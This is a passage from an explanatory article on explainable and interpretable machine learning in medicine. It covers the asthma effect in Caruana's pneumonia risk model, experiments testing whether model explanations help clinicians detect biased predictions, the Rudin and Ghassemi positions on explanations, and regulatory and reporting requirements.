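log-odds = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The algorithm learns each function fⱼ from the data as a curve, so a doctor can see on a graph how the risk changes with age or temperature. Each fᵢⱼ covers two features and can be shown as a heat map. On test patients, the AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, so the readable model predicted at least as well as both.

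The model learned the asthma effect again. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, which researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, and they recommend investigating this before changing the model. Other graphs showed oddities in the data. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had not measured it or had considered it normal, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

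An MDI ranking would have listed asthma as an important feature without showing the main problem, which was that the model used asthma to lower the predicted risk. Asthma is a known danger in pneumonia, so a doctor would probably have taken its place in the list as a sign that the model was sound.

The other checks on the explanation would not have helped much, because the asthma effect matches the model's computation and should recur wherever hospitals treat these patients intensively. Medical knowledge exposed the error because doctors could see the direction of the effect and knew how hospitals treated asthma. This example is the strongest argument for comparing an explanation with medical knowledge, provided that reviewers look for contradictions rather than confirmation.

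Correcting the model is harder than finding the fault. The records contain few patients with asthma whom doctors treated as ordinary cases, so it is hard to estimate how large the corrected effect should be. Deleting the asthma column and retraining might not help either, because the model could partly infer asthma from wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are also features. A corrected model would probably have a slightly lower AUC on the test patients, because those with asthma received the same intensive care as their counterparts in the training data.

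Whether the model needs correcting depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the original version good for health insurers, who want to predict outcomes under existing care, but not for treatment decisions. Caruana and colleagues also caution against reading the curves as causal effects. Like the odds ratios in the Table 2 fallacy, the curves depend on which other features are in the model.

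### Experiments with clinicians

None of these checks shows whether an explanation helps the people who use it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) examined whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. In the study, 457 clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each clinician first judged two cases without a model, then six with a model's predictions. In three of these six, the model was deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions.

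The explanations were heatmaps that marked the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted irrelevant signs of age such as low bone density. Without a model, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows changes from that baseline in percentage points.

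| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw explanations were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who did not (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment therefore could not rule out a moderate benefit from explanations, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave accuracy below the baseline. On these averages, showing the model's predictions would do more harm than good if more than about 20% of them were biased, or about 33% if explanations were shown too. The results are too uncertain to establish that the two thresholds differ.

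Experiments on tabular data are more relevant to feature rankings than experiments with heatmaps. Prelaj and colleagues ran one with 20 doctors, half of them lung cancer specialists. Each doctor judged ten patients, first alone and then with a logistic regression's prediction and its global and local SHAP plots. The doctors' accuracy in predicting whether the cancer would stay under control rose from 57% to 65%. They recognised 87% of the patients whose cancer stayed under control, up from 72%, but were slightly worse at recognising those whose cancer did not.

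The doctors adopted correct suggestions 74.5% of the time. But the lung specialists also followed 72.2% of the incorrect ones, and the other doctors followed 63.6%. The SHAP plots evidently did little to help the specialists tell good advice from bad. The experiment also cannot show that the plots caused the improvement, because the doctors received the prediction and the explanation together and judged the same patients a second time.

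*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, an earlier experiment on the choice of antidepressants, examined correct and incorrect recommendations separately. When the recommendation was correct, the type of explanation made no detectable difference. When a wrong recommendation came with an explanation based on the patient's features, clinicians chose the right treatment 26.2% of the time, compared with 35.7% without a recommendation. This comparison combines the effect of the wrong recommendation with that of the explanation, but wrong recommendations with other types of explanation did not significantly lower accuracy.

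*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* measured whether explanations make physicians revise their estimates further toward computed advice. 32 physicians each estimated the survival chances of 59 patients, saw a computed estimate, and then revised their own. Weight on advice is the share of the distance to the computed estimate that a physician moves. For example, a physician who goes from 60% to 67% after seeing an estimate of 80% has a weight of 0.35. The median was 0.35 without explanations and 0.31 with them, so there was no sign that explanations made the advice more persuasive. Weight on advice does not measure whether the revised estimates were more accurate.

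Reviews of many experiments find no consistent benefit from explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and 29 used images or video.

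Jackson and colleagues also report that explanations of individual cases led to better performance than global ones in one study, and to more agreement with the advice in another. This is only indirect evidence against feature rankings, because the review describes the global explanations as information about a model's architecture and overall performance.

Experiments with three conditions can separate the benefit of the explanation from that of the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

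Many evaluations measure opinions instead of decisions. In Brown and colleagues' study, explanations that scored each feature raised self-reported trust the most, with an average rating of 0.54 on a scale from −2 to 2. But all five cases were high-risk patients whom the model had flagged, so the study could not show whether the extra trust was justified. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) found that intensive care physicians' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not match how much they looked at the explanations. The physicians also did not look noticeably more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of clinical systems and found that most relied on small groups of clinicians.

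A convincing experiment would randomise clinicians to see either the prediction alone or the prediction with its explanation. It would also include wrong predictions about as often as the model makes them. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice and lists this as a limitation. When all the advice is correct, an explanation that makes people agree with everything looks successful.

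Another useful control is a deliberately wrong explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes one for a model that recommends insulin doses. The researchers shuffled the contributions among the features, had experts check that the result did not resemble a rare but plausible case, and showed it to clinicians without telling them it was wrong. If clinicians do equally well with the real and shuffled explanations, any benefit cannot come from the information about the model in the real ones.

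Better predictions do not guarantee better decisions. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues found that predicted mortality risks made clinicians' prognoses more accurate but did not change their decisions about palliative care referrals or end-of-life planning. They did not test explanations, but their result shows why an experiment that does should measure the decisions the explanations are supposed to improve.

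### Validate the performance or simplify the model

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current methods cannot reliably explain single predictions to doctors or patients. A heatmap may show which part of an image influenced a prediction without showing what in that part mattered, and people tend to fill the gap with a reason that makes sense to them. They recommended validating a model's performance thoroughly as a more direct way to justify trust, and thought explanations were useful mainly for examining a model's overall behaviour. Jabbour's results support their doubts about showing explanations to clinicians at the bedside.

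Cynthia Rudin takes a different position in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that an explanation computed for a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, nobody would need the model. Rudin therefore recommends models that people can inspect directly, and holds that they are often as accurate as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features. The pneumonia data fit this claim well.

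The asthma case also shows a limit of validating a model's performance. Tests on past records could not have exposed the danger, even with records from other hospitals, if those hospitals also treated patients with asthma intensively. A randomised trial in which the model guided admissions could have exposed it, but only after patients with asthma had been sent home, so it is much safer to inspect the model's learned effects first.

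A readable model can still be hard to interpret. Caruana and colleagues also built one for hospital readmissions, with 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms. That was too many to examine in full, so they discussed the six leading terms for each of three patients. Even in a small logistic regression, correlated features and suppressor variables can make the coefficients misleading.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* answers both objections by arguing that explanations can be useful without reproducing a model's exact reasoning, just as doctors rely on colleagues' explanations that may not match how those colleagues reached their conclusions. The paper cites an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the model's output came with a heatmap. However, the mixed results in Jackson's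 review suggest that developers have to demonstrate such a benefit for each system and task.

For tabular patient data, the two positions are compatible. A hospital can choose a readable model if it is about as accurate as a random forest, have clinicians check it for effects in the wrong direction, and test its performance on new patients. If only a complex model is accurate enough, explanations can help its developers find faults, but they should not replace evidence of how well the model performs.

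### What regulators and reporting guidelines require

According to the University of Michigan, the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption.

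In 2024, the American, Canadian and British regulators jointly published guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, manufacturers should tell users about a device's intended use, performance, limitations and, when available, its logic. A manufacturer could provide all this information without having shown that it helps clinicians recognise a wrong prediction.

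Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, researchers should describe the full model in enough detail for others to calculate predictions for new patients, and report its performance with confidence intervals, including for important patient groups. Another hospital could then check an explanation against the model and repeat it on its own patients. A table of odds ratios without the model's constant or a bar chart of MDI scores does not meet the first requirement, because nobody could calculate a patient's risk from either.
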